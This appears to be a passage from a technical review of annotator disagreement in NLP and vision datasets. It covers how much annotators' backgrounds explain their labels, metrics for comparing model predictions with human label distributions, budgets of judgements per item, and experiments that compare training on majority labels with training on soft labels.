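All these projects rest on the idea that people's backgrounds help to explain their judgements. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much. For ten sets of judgements, they calculated the share of the variation that comes from the text and the share that comes from what the dataset records about the annotator. For comparison, they applied the same method to Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election.

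The table gives some of their results. Much of the variation between judgements arises because some texts are more offensive than others, not because annotators disagree. The last column is a rough calculation from their figures that excludes the variation between texts.

| Question | Due to the text | Due to background | Background's share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour acceptable? (mostly US annotators) | 33.5% | 9.7% | 14.6% |
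| Is this post toxic? | 24.3% | 10.6% | 14.0% |
| Is this post ironic? | 19.8% | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| How offensive is this comment? | 29.0% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| How polite is this email? | 44.0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? (volunteers in 87 countries) | 50.8% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Whom did you vote for? | – | 71.9% | 71.9% |

The figures for toxic posts and for voting are higher partly because "background" there includes attitudes and habits as well as characteristics such as age. Hu and Collier's method adds up the effects of separate characteristics, so it would miss the effect of a combination such as the one Homan and colleagues found for East Asian women.

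A newer estimate is no higher. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement about the same text each characteristic explained on its own. No characteristic explained more than 6.2 per cent in any of three datasets, and the maximum in DICES was 1.7 per cent. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Homan and colleagues report 28 per cent for DICES, but their calculation also includes the phase of data collection. One phase used different conversations, and the largest differences in their results were between phases.

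Groups can differ noticeably even when group membership explains little of the variation in answers. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, equally large, call a reply unsafe. Despite this ten-point gap, group membership explains only 1 per cent of the variation (0.05² / 0.25), and two people from the same group agree just one percentage point more often than two from different groups. Knowing someone's group therefore barely helps in guessing that person's answer. In an average over a thousand people per group, individual differences largely cancel out and the gap is clear. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason why background information did little to improve predictions for individuals but helped with averages. With about 25 people per group, as in DICES-350, a ten-point gap on one conversation could easily arise by chance.

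Some apparent group differences may not be real. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed a dataset of offensive comments in which an earlier study had found effects of annotators' characteristics. Once their model accounted for each annotator's personal habits, no characteristic had a clear effect by itself. The same was true in a hate speech dataset. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that an apparent effect of gender disappeared after such a correction. The 13,036 judgements of offensive comments came from only 262 annotators, so an analysis that treats every judgement as independent greatly overstates the evidence about groups.

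In the offensive comments, the effects that remained depended on the text. For example, hateful words raised older annotators' scores more than younger annotators' scores. Maurer and colleagues' method deliberately pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it can't rule out modest differences. But the results suggest that it is better to ask which comments older people find more offensive than whether they find comments more offensive in general.

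Background can't explain all disagreement. In the repeat test by Abercrombie and colleagues, roughly three-quarters of it came from people changing their own answers. If other tasks are similar, the highest figures in the table for ordinary annotation are not as small as they look, because background could explain only about a quarter of the disagreement.

### Groups are not single voices

Averages by group can lead people to speak of "the Black view" or "what women think". In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested whether groups in DICES-350 have a shared view. They divided the agreement among a group's members by those members' agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To see which ratios could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the annotators' profiles and recalculated the ratios.

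| Group | Annotators | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latin American women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The agreement scores are corrected for chance, as kappa is, and they were low even in the group that agreed most. White women agreed less with one another than with people outside their group, and so did Asian women. An average for Asian women would describe a position that few of them hold. Because there were many groups with few people in each, only the ratio for White men remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They attribute it to White men's shared tendency to choose "safe", which they did nearly three times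 as often as "unsafe".

Narrower categories sometimes reveal patterns that broader ones hide. In DIVE, the youngest annotators as a whole were hardly more united than expected by chance (a ratio of 1.04), but the youngest Black annotators had a ratio of about 1.4. Homan and colleagues' opposite results for East Asian and South Asian women would partly cancel out in a single category for Asian women. However, each subdivision leaves fewer people in each group and makes them easier to identify.

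A dataset with individual judgements contains all of each annotator's answers, sometimes on hundreds of sensitive items. Someone who knows a few facts about an annotator may be able to find that person's record. PRISM has only one participant from Brazil and one from Malaysia, so each could be picked out by country alone, and the dataset also contains their conversations and descriptions of their beliefs. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, searched the text for personal details and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain. Participants could also decline to answer questions about themselves, which protects them but limits the analysis. In Homan and colleagues' study, 44 of the 252 people gave no ethnicity.

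Merging small groups is another safeguard, but it can defeat the purpose of recording backgrounds. To protect anonymity, Homan and colleagues combined four Middle Eastern or North African annotators, two people who preferred not to state their ethnicity and one who had chosen "other" into a single category called "Other". Their model estimated that this group was 2.6 times as likely as White annotators to answer something other than "safe". This is one of the largest ethnic differences in the study, although the seven people in the group may have nothing in common.

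## How closeness to human judgements is measured, and how many judgements it takes

When each item has many judgements, a model's prediction can be partly right. Suppose half of the annotators find a comment offensive and half don't, while a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.2 and "not offensive" a probability of 0.8. The prediction reflects some disagreement but puts too much probability on "not offensive". It can score as mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on the measure.

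### One prediction, several scores

In the table, p is the share of annotators who chose an answer, q is the model's probability for that answer, and m is the midpoint between p and q. Σ means summing over all answers, and H is entropy, which is 1 for an even split between two answers.

| Measure | Formula | Score here | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | Σ abs(p − q) | 0.6 | 0 |
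| Total variation distance | half the Manhattan distance | 0.3 | 0 |
| Soft accuracy | Σ min(p, q) | 0.7 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Σ p log₂(p/q) | 0.32 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon score | 1 − ½[KL(p, m) + KL(q, m)] | 0.93 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | −Σ p log₂ q | 1.32 | 1 |
| Entropy gap | H(q) − H(p) | −0.28 | 0 |

Soft accuracy is the overlap between the two distributions, here 0.2 + 0.5. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance, so it contains the same information as the Manhattan distance. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) adapted the measure from research on satellite images, where one patch of land can be part water and part forest.

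For the Jensen–Shannon score, the midpoint is (0.35, 0.65). The KL divergence from this midpoint is 0.068 for the annotators' distribution and 0.078 for the model's. The average is 0.073, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score of 0.927. Nie and colleagues instead report the square root of the average, which would be 0.27 here, so their figures are not comparable with those of studies that omit the square root.

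Cross-entropy is a standard training objective for classifiers, and the organizers of the competition with the "hi" item used it to score earlier editions. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it in 2025, citing Rizzi and colleagues (2024), who had found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively in several ways and that Manhattan or straight-line distance suits yes/no tasks better. Rizzi and colleagues also found that the measures they examined have limitations when there are more than two possible answers.

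Cross-entropy can give a perfect prediction and a poor one the same score. A model that exactly predicts an even split gets a cross-entropy of 1, and so does a model that gives only 0.5 to an answer everyone chose. The score is also infinite if even one annotator in a hundred picks an answer that the model gave a probability of zero. KL divergence subtracts the annotators' entropy, which solves the first problem but not the second. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking of models tested on the same items.

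Ordered scales need a measure that accounts for how far apart the answers are. Of the four ratings of "hi", half are 1, a quarter are 2 and a quarter are 3. Suppose one model wrongly moves the last quarter from 3 to 4 and another moves it to 6. Both have a Manhattan distance of 0.5. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each share by the number of steps it moves, so the first model's error is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and the second's is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Leonardelli and colleagues use this distance for the sarcasm and paraphrase ratings.

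Entropy correlation is the correlation, across a set of items, between the entropy of the annotators' answers and the entropy of the model's prediction. A high value means that the model tends to be less certain on items where the annotators are more divided. The measure does not depend on which answer the model favours, so a model that predicts 0.8/0.2 when the annotators split 0.2/0.8 is not penalised.

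Distance measures have the opposite weakness. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model that answers about 0.5 to every yes/no question scores well on contested items, because their vote shares are also near 0.5. Such a model would get perfect soft accuracy on the comment in the example. But it can't rank contested items above unanimous ones, and a measure based on entropy would reveal this.

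Leonardelli and colleagues also check predictions about individual annotators, which none of the measures above does. They use the annotator error rate, the share of annotators whose answers the model gets wrong. If two annotators say yes and two say no, a model that predicts the opposite answer for each of them has the right label distribution but an error rate of 100 per cent. For ordered scales, Leonardelli and colleagues average the distances between predicted and actual ratings and divide by the range of the scale. If four annotators rate "hi" 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, a model that predicts 1 for all of them has errors of 0, 2, 0 and 1. The average is 0.75, or 15 per cent of the scale's range.

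### Why the Jensen–Shannon score looks generous

Kurniawan and colleagues use an inequality published by Lin in 1991 to prove that soft accuracy cannot exceed the Jensen–Shannon score. A guessing game also shows why this is true. A coin toss selects either the annotators or the model, and the selected side supplies one answer at random from its distribution. A player who knows both distributions then guesses which side the answer came from.

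In the example, "offensive" comes from the annotators with probability 0.25 (half of 0.5) and from the model with probability 0.1 (half of 0.2). The player therefore guesses the annotators, which adds 0.1 to the chance of error. "Not offensive" comes from the annotators with probability 0.25 and from the model with probability 0.4, so the player guesses the model, which adds 0.25. The total chance of error is 0.35, half the soft accuracy.

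The Jensen–Shannon score is the player's average remaining uncertainty about the coin, measured as entropy. If the player's best guess has a chance e of being wrong, the entropy is at least 2e, because its curve rises from 0 at e = 0 to 1 at e = 0.5 and lies above the straight line between those points. Soft accuracy is twice the player's average chance of error, so the Jensen–Shannon score is at least as high as the soft accuracy.

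Kurniawan and colleagues warn that a score of 0.93 for such a skewed prediction may be misleading. The two measures usually rank predictions similarly, with correlations above 0.9 on randomly generated data, but a model can look much better on one than on the other.

### Asking lawyers which predictions they prefer

To find out which measures match expert opinion, Kurniawan and colleagues used descriptions of legal problems written by people seeking help from Justice Connect, an Australian charity. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers had assigned each text to one or more of 33 areas of law. The researchers trained each of two language models, RoBERTa and the much larger LLaMA 3, in 13 ways.

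Eighteen lawyers then read 445 of the texts. For each text, they chose the relevant areas themselves before seeing predictions from two training methods. They then said which method was more accurate, or chose both or neither. The researchers used about 1,250 of these judgements to calculate a score for each method, which rises when lawyers prefer that method and rises more when the other method has a high score. The table shows how closely each measure's scores for the methods correlated with the scores from the lawyers' judgements.

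| Measure | RoBERTa | LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Soft F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Jensen–Shannon score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Soft F1 extends soft accuracy to items that can have several labels. It is twice the total overlap between the human and model shares, divided by the sum of all those shares. On these texts, RoBERTa trained on majority labels had a soft F1 of 0.645 but a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.985. Most of the 33 areas are irrelevant to any one problem, and the Jensen–Shannon score counts each irrelevant area that the model leaves out as a perfect match.

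Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both measures and focusing on soft F1 when readers need to understand the number. Their test only weakly supports that advice. Ordinary F1, which ignores minority opinions, did almost as well as soft F1 for RoBERTa, and none of the correlations for LLaMA 3 was statistically significant. Each correlation was also calculated from at most 13 methods.

The researchers also conclude that entropy correlation is a poor measure, but their test was unlikely to favour it. Entropy correlation reflects whether a model is more uncertain about contested texts than about clear ones, and a lawyer can't see this by comparing two predictions for one text. The lawyers were also judging which prediction was more accurate in their own view, not how well it reflected the range of opinion among lawyers.

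### When a system has to choose one answer

Many systems have to make a single decision, such as whether to remove a comment. If 60 per cent of annotators choose A, a system that answers A agrees with 60 per cent of them, and no other answer does better. In a dataset where half the items are unanimous and half split 60–40, the highest possible agreement is therefore 80 per cent. Matching the label distribution does not raise this maximum. A system that answered A at random 60 per cent of the time, and B otherwise, would agree with only 52 per cent of annotators on the split items (0.6² + 0.4²).

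A model that always predicts the majority label scores 100 per cent when accuracy is measured against that label, which hides the limit on how often it can agree with individual annotators. On items where annotators split 60 to 40, a typical annotator would score only 60 per cent, so the model would seem superhuman while still disagreeing with four people in ten. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes a related argument about medicine and other fields where experts disagree. Even an expert can rarely score highly unless the recorded answers are nearly certain, and when the answers are very uncertain, an expert may do no better than random guessing.

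Stutz and colleagues examined this problem using photographs of skin conditions for which specialists had listed several possible diagnoses. They treated the correct diagnosis as uncertain instead of using the conventional method of merging the lists into one answer. Many of the cases were highly uncertain, and the conventional method had overestimated how well AI systems performed.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, adjust scores for disagreement but try not to count slips as opinions. They define an annotator's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. Their method then has three steps:

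1. Estimate how often a recorded judgement differs from the annotator's primary label, using items that the same person judged more than once. If there are no repeats, estimate it from patterns in the table of annotators and items.
2. Use that rate to estimate how primary labels are distributed for each item.
3. Compare the classifier's single decision with each annotator's primary label instead of with the majority label.

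In a simplified example, 30 per cent of the recorded judgements on a comment are "toxic" and one judgement in ten is a slip. The share of people who really find the comment toxic is then 25 per cent, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Correcting for slips therefore makes people appear to agree more, which usually helps the classifier.

Even so, scores for judging online comments fell sharply. Published models for a popular toxicity task had reached 0.95 on ROC AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. After the adjustment, a perfect predictor of the majority labels would score only 0.73. This is a ceiling for the task, so it doesn't show how far any published model's score would fall. Scores for tasks such as recognizing objects in pictures hardly changed.

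The adjustment depends on how well the repeated items capture wavering. Gordon and colleagues estimate slips partly from questions repeated as attention checks. These may miss wavering that would show up after a longer gap, such as the two weeks in Abercrombie and colleagues' test. If the estimate of slips is too low, the method counts some wavering as firm disagreement and lowers the score too much. Someone who could equally well give either answer may not have a primary label.

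### Calibration when annotators disagree

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 70 per cent of the predictions it makes with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps. A prediction normally counts as correct if it matches the majority label.

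Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that measuring calibration against the majority label makes no sense for contested items. If a hundred items all split 60–40 and a model gives the majority answer a probability of 0.6 each time, its predictions match the annotators exactly. But its top answer is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100 per cent while its confidence is 60 per cent, which gives a calibration error of 0.4. A model that gave the majority answer a probability of 1 every time would have an error of zero.

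They propose judging each item separately by comparing the model's probabilities with the vote shares, its ranking of the answers with the annotators' ranking, and its entropy with theirs. Two of these measures appear in the first table as total variation distance and the entropy gap. The gap of −0.28 means that the model's probabilities are less spread out across the answers than the annotators' votes. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) takes the absolute value of each item's gap before averaging, since otherwise too much confidence on one item could cancel out too little on another.

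The choice of measure can reverse a result. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared two versions of a small language model on ChaosNLI, one trained on majority labels and the other on label distributions. The version trained on majority labels had the lower calibration error when measured against those labels, at 0.036 compared with 0.098. When the measure was the share of 100 votes each label received, the version trained on distributions had the lower error, at 0.031 compared with 0.090.

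### How far a small vote can be off

All these measures treat the recorded vote shares as the target, but the shares themselves are estimates. Count a judgement as 1 if the annotator chose a given answer and as 0 otherwise, and let p now be the share of the whole population that would choose it. A random judgement then averages p, and its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent judgements add up, so the total of K judgements has a variance of Kp(1 − p). Dividing the total by K to get a share divides the variance by K². The standard error, the typical distance between the recorded share and the true one, is the square root of the result:

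standard error = √(p(1 − p)/K)

If an answer's true share is 0.6, the standard error of its estimated share is 0.22 with five judgements and 0.05 with a hundred. The majority of five randomly chosen people would favour the less popular answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for a hundred people. Halving the standard error takes four times as many judgements.

Sampling error also lowers the scores of good models. A model that correctly predicted a true split of 60–40 would have an average soft accuracy of only 0.83 when tested against five judgements per item, and 0.96 against a hundred. A soft accuracy of 0.8 can therefore be close to the best possible result on a dataset with few judgements per item, but well below it on a dataset with many.

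Training on only a few judgements per pair affects scores on some measures more than on others. Kohli trained models on 2,179 ChaosNLI pairs, using 3 to 100 randomly chosen judgements per pair. Training on 100-vote distributions instead of majority labels improved the scores, and the last two columns of the table show how much of that improvement each number of judgements achieved.

| Judgements per item | Standard error at p = 0.6 | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
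|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 98% | 98% |

The most common answer has the largest influence on KL divergence, and a few judgements give a fair idea of its share. Entropy also depends on the rarer answers, which a small group of annotators can easily miss. Kohli found a similar difference on DICES-990, where three judgements per item gave 90 per cent of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62 per cent of the improvement in entropy correlation. Kohli suggests about 10 judgements per item for KL divergence and 20 to 50 for entropy correlation, and expects the numbers to vary between tasks. Testing always used all the available judgements, so these figures apply only to training data.

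Collecting more judgements reduces only the error due to chance. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs* (2024) notes that scoring a model against vote shares assumes that the annotators resemble the system's eventual users and that their ratings contain no errors. A thousand votes from an unrepresentative crowd, or from people who all saw the same AI suggestion, would give a precise but biased estimate.

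### More items or more judgements per item

With a budget for 1,000 judgements, a team could ask one person about each of 1,000 items or 20 people about each of 50. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to test which is better for comparing two models. They estimated how opinions vary across items in several real datasets and generated artificial items with similar splits. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human ones, while model B's came from a version of that distribution mixed with noise. Since A is better by construction, a good test should detect the difference.

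The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgements and from 1 to 500 judgements per item. The table shows some of their results with 30 per cent noise. Each budget listed is the smallest they tried that gave a statistically significant difference. The last two columns show how many judgements per item, at that budget, gave the clearest significance test and the most precise estimate of the difference.

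| Dataset | Measure | Budget | Per item, clearest test | Per item, most precise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Accuracy | 2,500 | 1 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Manhattan distance | 1,000 | 120 | 5 |
| DICES-350 | Accuracy | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| DICES-350 | Manhattan distance | 500 | 80 | 7 |
| Offensive posts, 21 countries | Accuracy | 2,500 | 2 | 1 |
| Offensive posts, 21 countries | Manhattan distance | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |

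For accuracy against the majority label, more items were usually better than more judgements per item. An exception was a set of posts about jobs, which had 12 possible answers and where 100 judgements per item worked best even for accuracy. The simulated models also gave several answers per item, which the researchers reduced to a majority answer. With more answers, the majority hid more of model B's mistakes, so B caught up with A.

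In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the study's advice for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five judgements per item are often too few, that reliable tests often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 judgements in total can be enough if the team divides them well.

The larger numbers in the table are poor guides for designing a real test. A thousand judgements at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and 500 at 80 per item cover six conversations. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B is equally noisy on every item, but a real model may fail on slang or sarcasm that eight comments would not include. The most precise estimates of Manhattan distance needed only five to seven judgements per item, so a thousand judgements could cover up to 200 comments. Part of the benefit of more judgements may also come from sampling the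 models' own answers more often, which costs little. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

Other simulations favour collecting more judgements per item over covering more items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that as many as 100 judgements per item can make results more reproducible than fewer judgements on more items. Gruber and colleagues (2024) instead tried to recover the underlying types of item from inference votes, and succeeded with many votes on each of a few items but not with a few votes on each of many items.

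Most such calculations treat judgements as independent, although one annotator usually judges many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for this. A significant result then required a larger budget, and the best number of judgements per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

### Sending extra judgements where they help

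A team can collect more judgements for some items than for others. By the standard error formula, the average variance of the vote shares is lowest when each item's number of judgements is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of votes for one of two labels. Suppose that, of 100 items, 10 split evenly and 90 split 99 to 1. With about 2,000 judgements, the best plan is to collect 72 for each evenly split item and 14 for each of the others. The estimates are then as precise on average as if every item had 34 judgements, compared with 20 each if the judgements were divided equally.

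The saving is much smaller when disagreement is common. If annotators split evenly on half the items and 95 to 5 on the other half, the best division of judgements among the items saves only about 13 per cent of them.

The team first has to find the contested items. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017), an early study with up to 1,000 labels per item, found that vote shares settled long before 1,000 labels. It suggested using active learning, in which software chooses what to label next, to identify the items that need more labels. A simple version would collect five judgements per item, then more where those five disagree. But if opinion on an item really splits 90–10, five people will still all agree 59 per cent of the time, so this rule would often leave such items with too few votes. The pilot study for ChaosNLI found such hidden disagreement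 in real data.

Software designed to find a single correct answer can make the opposite mistake and collect too many judgements. It might keep requesting them for the parachute item, whose 50–50 vote would still look unresolved after a hundred. The standard error is a better stopping rule for a label distribution. After a hundred votes it is 0.05, so the team knows fairly precisely that opinion is evenly divided and can spend the rest of its budget on other items.

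## Training experiments that compare majority labels with label distributions

Developers can train a model on label distributions as well as test it against them. To find out whether this training helps, researchers usually train two copies of a model on the same items, one with majority labels and the other with label distributions. They then compare each copy's predictions with annotators' judgements of new items.

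### From votes to a training signal

A classifier scores every possible answer, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. During training, the software runs the model on an item, calculates an error called the loss, and adjusts the model slightly to reduce it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 if it is 0.1.

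Suppose seven of ten annotators call a comment offensive, and the model currently gives "offensive" a probability of 0.9.

- With the majority label, the target is simply "offensive". The loss is 0.105 and falls as the probability approaches 1, so training pushes the model from 0.9 towards certainty.
- In soft-label training, the target is the distribution (0.7, 0.3). The loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.764. It is lowest when the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.7, so training pushes the model down.
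- In repeated labelling, the comment enters the training data ten times, seven times as offensive and three times as not offensive. Seven copies push the probability up and three push it down.

Soft-label training and repeated labelling have the same effect on average. Let z_k be the model's score for answer k and p_k that answer's share of the votes. The model's probability for the answer is q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). If the label is y, the loss is:

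−ln q_y = ln Σ exp(z_j) − z_y

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a score rises. For this loss, it is q_k − 1 for the answer that matches the label and q_k for every other answer. If the software draws the label at random from the annotators' judgements, answer k comes up with probability p_k. On average, therefore:

loss = −Σ p_k ln q_k

gradient for answer k = q_k − p_k

These are exactly the loss and gradient of soft-label training. The gradient is the prediction minus the vote share, so the model stops changing when the two match. In the example, each "offensive" judgement gives a gradient of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and each of the others gives 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. The average is (7 × −0.1 + 3 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.2, the same as the prediction minus the vote share, 0.9 − 0.7.

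Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that training on one judgement at a time gives the same average gradient as training on the full label distribution, and they calculate the noise it adds. For answer k, the variance of the gradient is p_k(1 − p_k), which is zero for a unanimous item and largest for an evenly split one.

Kurniawan and colleagues point out that repeated labelling makes the ChaosNLI training data 100 times larger. Soft-label training needs each item only once. Repeated labelling also gives an item with ten judgements twice the influence of an item with five. Some studies, such as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines hateful posts, use KL divergence as the loss instead of cross-entropy. This makes no difference to training, because KL divergence is cross-entropy minus the entropy of the annotators' labels, which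 the model can't change.

### Early results on photographs and digits

Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of image classifier on the CIFAR-10H photographs, using either the official label for each photograph or the distribution of about 51 judgements of it. Training on the distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on other photographs from the same collection. On a deliberately unfamiliar set, in which an ibex counted as a deer and a zebra as a horse, it raised accuracy from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent. Cross-entropy against the official labels fell by 29 per cent on the familiar photographs and by 38 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. Classifiers trained on distributions were much less confident when wrong but only slightly less confident when right. They were also more resistant to images altered to cause mistakes.

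Collecting 51 judgements per photograph gave the experiment a label distribution, but it can also correct a wrong official label. Such corrections must be rare in CIFAR-10H, where 95 per cent of judgements matched the official label, but in other datasets they could account for much of the benefit.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects using MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. About six of their 480 annotators judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits. They then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the new distributions. The table shows accuracy on contested images, measured against the original labels.

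| Network | Original labels | New majority labels | New distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 56.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Two hidden layers | 57.9% | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| LeNet, an early image classifier | 72.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |

Distributions did better than majority labels from the same annotators by one to four points, so the benefit does not come only from corrected labels. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which was often one or two points. Testing the models on the new majority labels instead of the original ones had an effect of similar size, raising accuracy on contested images by about three points whatever the training labels were. Researchers who re-annotate their test data could mistake this gain for an effect of training. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the greater benefit of distributions is better calibration on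 difficult images.

### Which method works best

Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) trained one model to predict both the majority label and the label distribution, with a separate output for each. The outputs share most of the network, and the training loss is the sum of their two losses. The researchers suggested that label distributions are especially likely to help with ambiguous items.

The survey *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) compared the main methods on several language and image datasets. Their ranking depended heavily on the dataset and the measure of success. Where each item had many judgements from good annotators, training on soft labels did better than training on single labels, even when the test was agreement with a single correct label. With fewer or poorer judgements, combining single and soft labels usually did best on that test.

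Kurniawan and colleagues later tested 14 methods on six datasets: hateful tweets about Brexit, offensive tweets, misogynistic Arabic tweets, ChaosNLI, texts about moral values and the legal problems that lawyers had sorted. They used models of about 100 million parameters and, for the English datasets, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion. They counted the two halves of ChaosNLI separately, so they had 13 combinations of data and model and, with six measures for each, 78 settings.

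Repeated labelling and soft-label training, the two simplest methods for using all the judgements, each clearly beat majority labels in 68 of the 78 settings. The table shows the exceptions for each method.

| Data and model | Repeated labelling | Soft-label training |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic misogyny, small model | 5 of 6 measures | 2 of 6 |
| Brexit hate speech, LLaMA 3 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Offensive tweets, LLaMA 3 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
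| Legal problems, LLaMA 3 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Fifteen of the 20 exceptions involve accuracy or F1 against the majority label, which is what the majority-label model learns to predict. The other five come from the Arabic tweets, the smallest dataset with the fewest judgements per item, or from LLaMA 3 on the Brexit tweets. The 78 settings are not independent tests, because the six measures are calculated from the same predictions.

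More elaborate methods seldom did better. The researchers trained some models directly on the measures used for testing, but repeated labelling and soft-label training matched or beat them in 23 of 26 settings, even on those measures. Some ways of using all the judgements made performance worse. One method compared the model's prediction with every judgement of an item but trained the model only on the closest match. It did consistently worse than majority labels on the Arabic tweets and ChaosNLI, probably because it reinforces the model's existing predictions.

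With LLaMA 3, repeated labelling beat soft-label training on ChaosNLI and the Brexit tweets. Since the two methods have the same target distribution, the difference must come from how training proceeds. Kurniawan and colleagues found that giving soft-label training as many steps as repeated labelling did not improve it, which ruled out the number of steps as the explanation. They suspect that large models benefit from training on one judgement at a time, but have not tested this.

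The lawyers who compared predictions about legal problems did not share this preference. Based on their choices, soft-label training ranked first among 13 methods for LLaMA 3, majority labels fourth and repeated labelling eighth. For the smaller RoBERTa, soft-label training ranked fifth, repeated labelling sixth and majority labels eighth.

### Learning from one judgement at a time

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh studied the order in which a network receives the judgements. They trained a standard image network on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H photographs and tested it on the other 2,000. In one method, they drew a random judgement for each photograph at the start of every pass through the data. This method has the same average loss as soft-label training but doesn't enlarge the dataset.

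They also included two common techniques that soften labels without information from annotators. Label smoothing moves a small, fixed share of the target probability from the correct answer to the others. Mixup blends pairs of photographs and their labels. The loss in the table is the cross-entropy against the annotators' vote shares, and all figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training labels | Loss | Accuracy | Entropy correlation |
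|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.73 | 0.857 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 0.859 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.55 | 0.882 | 0.25 |
| Label distributions | 0.51 | 0.869 | 0.39 |
| One random judgement per pass | 0.51 | 0.870 | 0.39 |

Training on label distributions instead of majority labels greatly reduced the loss but barely changed accuracy. Even a perfect model would have a loss of about 0.15, because the annotators disagree. The loss above that minimum fell from 0.57 to 0.36. Label smoothing and mixup also reduced the loss, so some of the benefit comes from making the network less certain. But they lowered the entropy correlation, while real vote shares raised it, because only the vote shares show which photographs the network should be less certain about.

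With all the judgements available, random judgements and distributions did equally well, as the derivation suggests. The researchers then simulated smaller groups of annotators. With five judgements per photograph, the loss was 0.59 for distributions and 0.56 for random judgements. With ten, the losses were 0.58 and 0.55.

They also tried using the recorded judgements one per pass, in two different fixed orders. All three ways of using single judgements had a lower average loss than distributions at 5, 10, 25 and 50 judgements. Five judgements give only a rough estimate of opinion, and the noise from single judgements may keep the network from fitting that estimate too closely. In line with this, the advantage tended to be larger for photographs whose few judgements differed more from the full distribution, though the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16).

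Each setting had only five runs, and none of the 12 comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The loss for distributions was higher with 50 judgements than with 25, which shows how much such averages can vary by chance.

The randomly drawn judgement for each photograph also has to change often during training. When the software drew a new one only every 50 passes, giving each photograph four draws over the 200 passes of training, the loss rose from 0.50 to 0.67.

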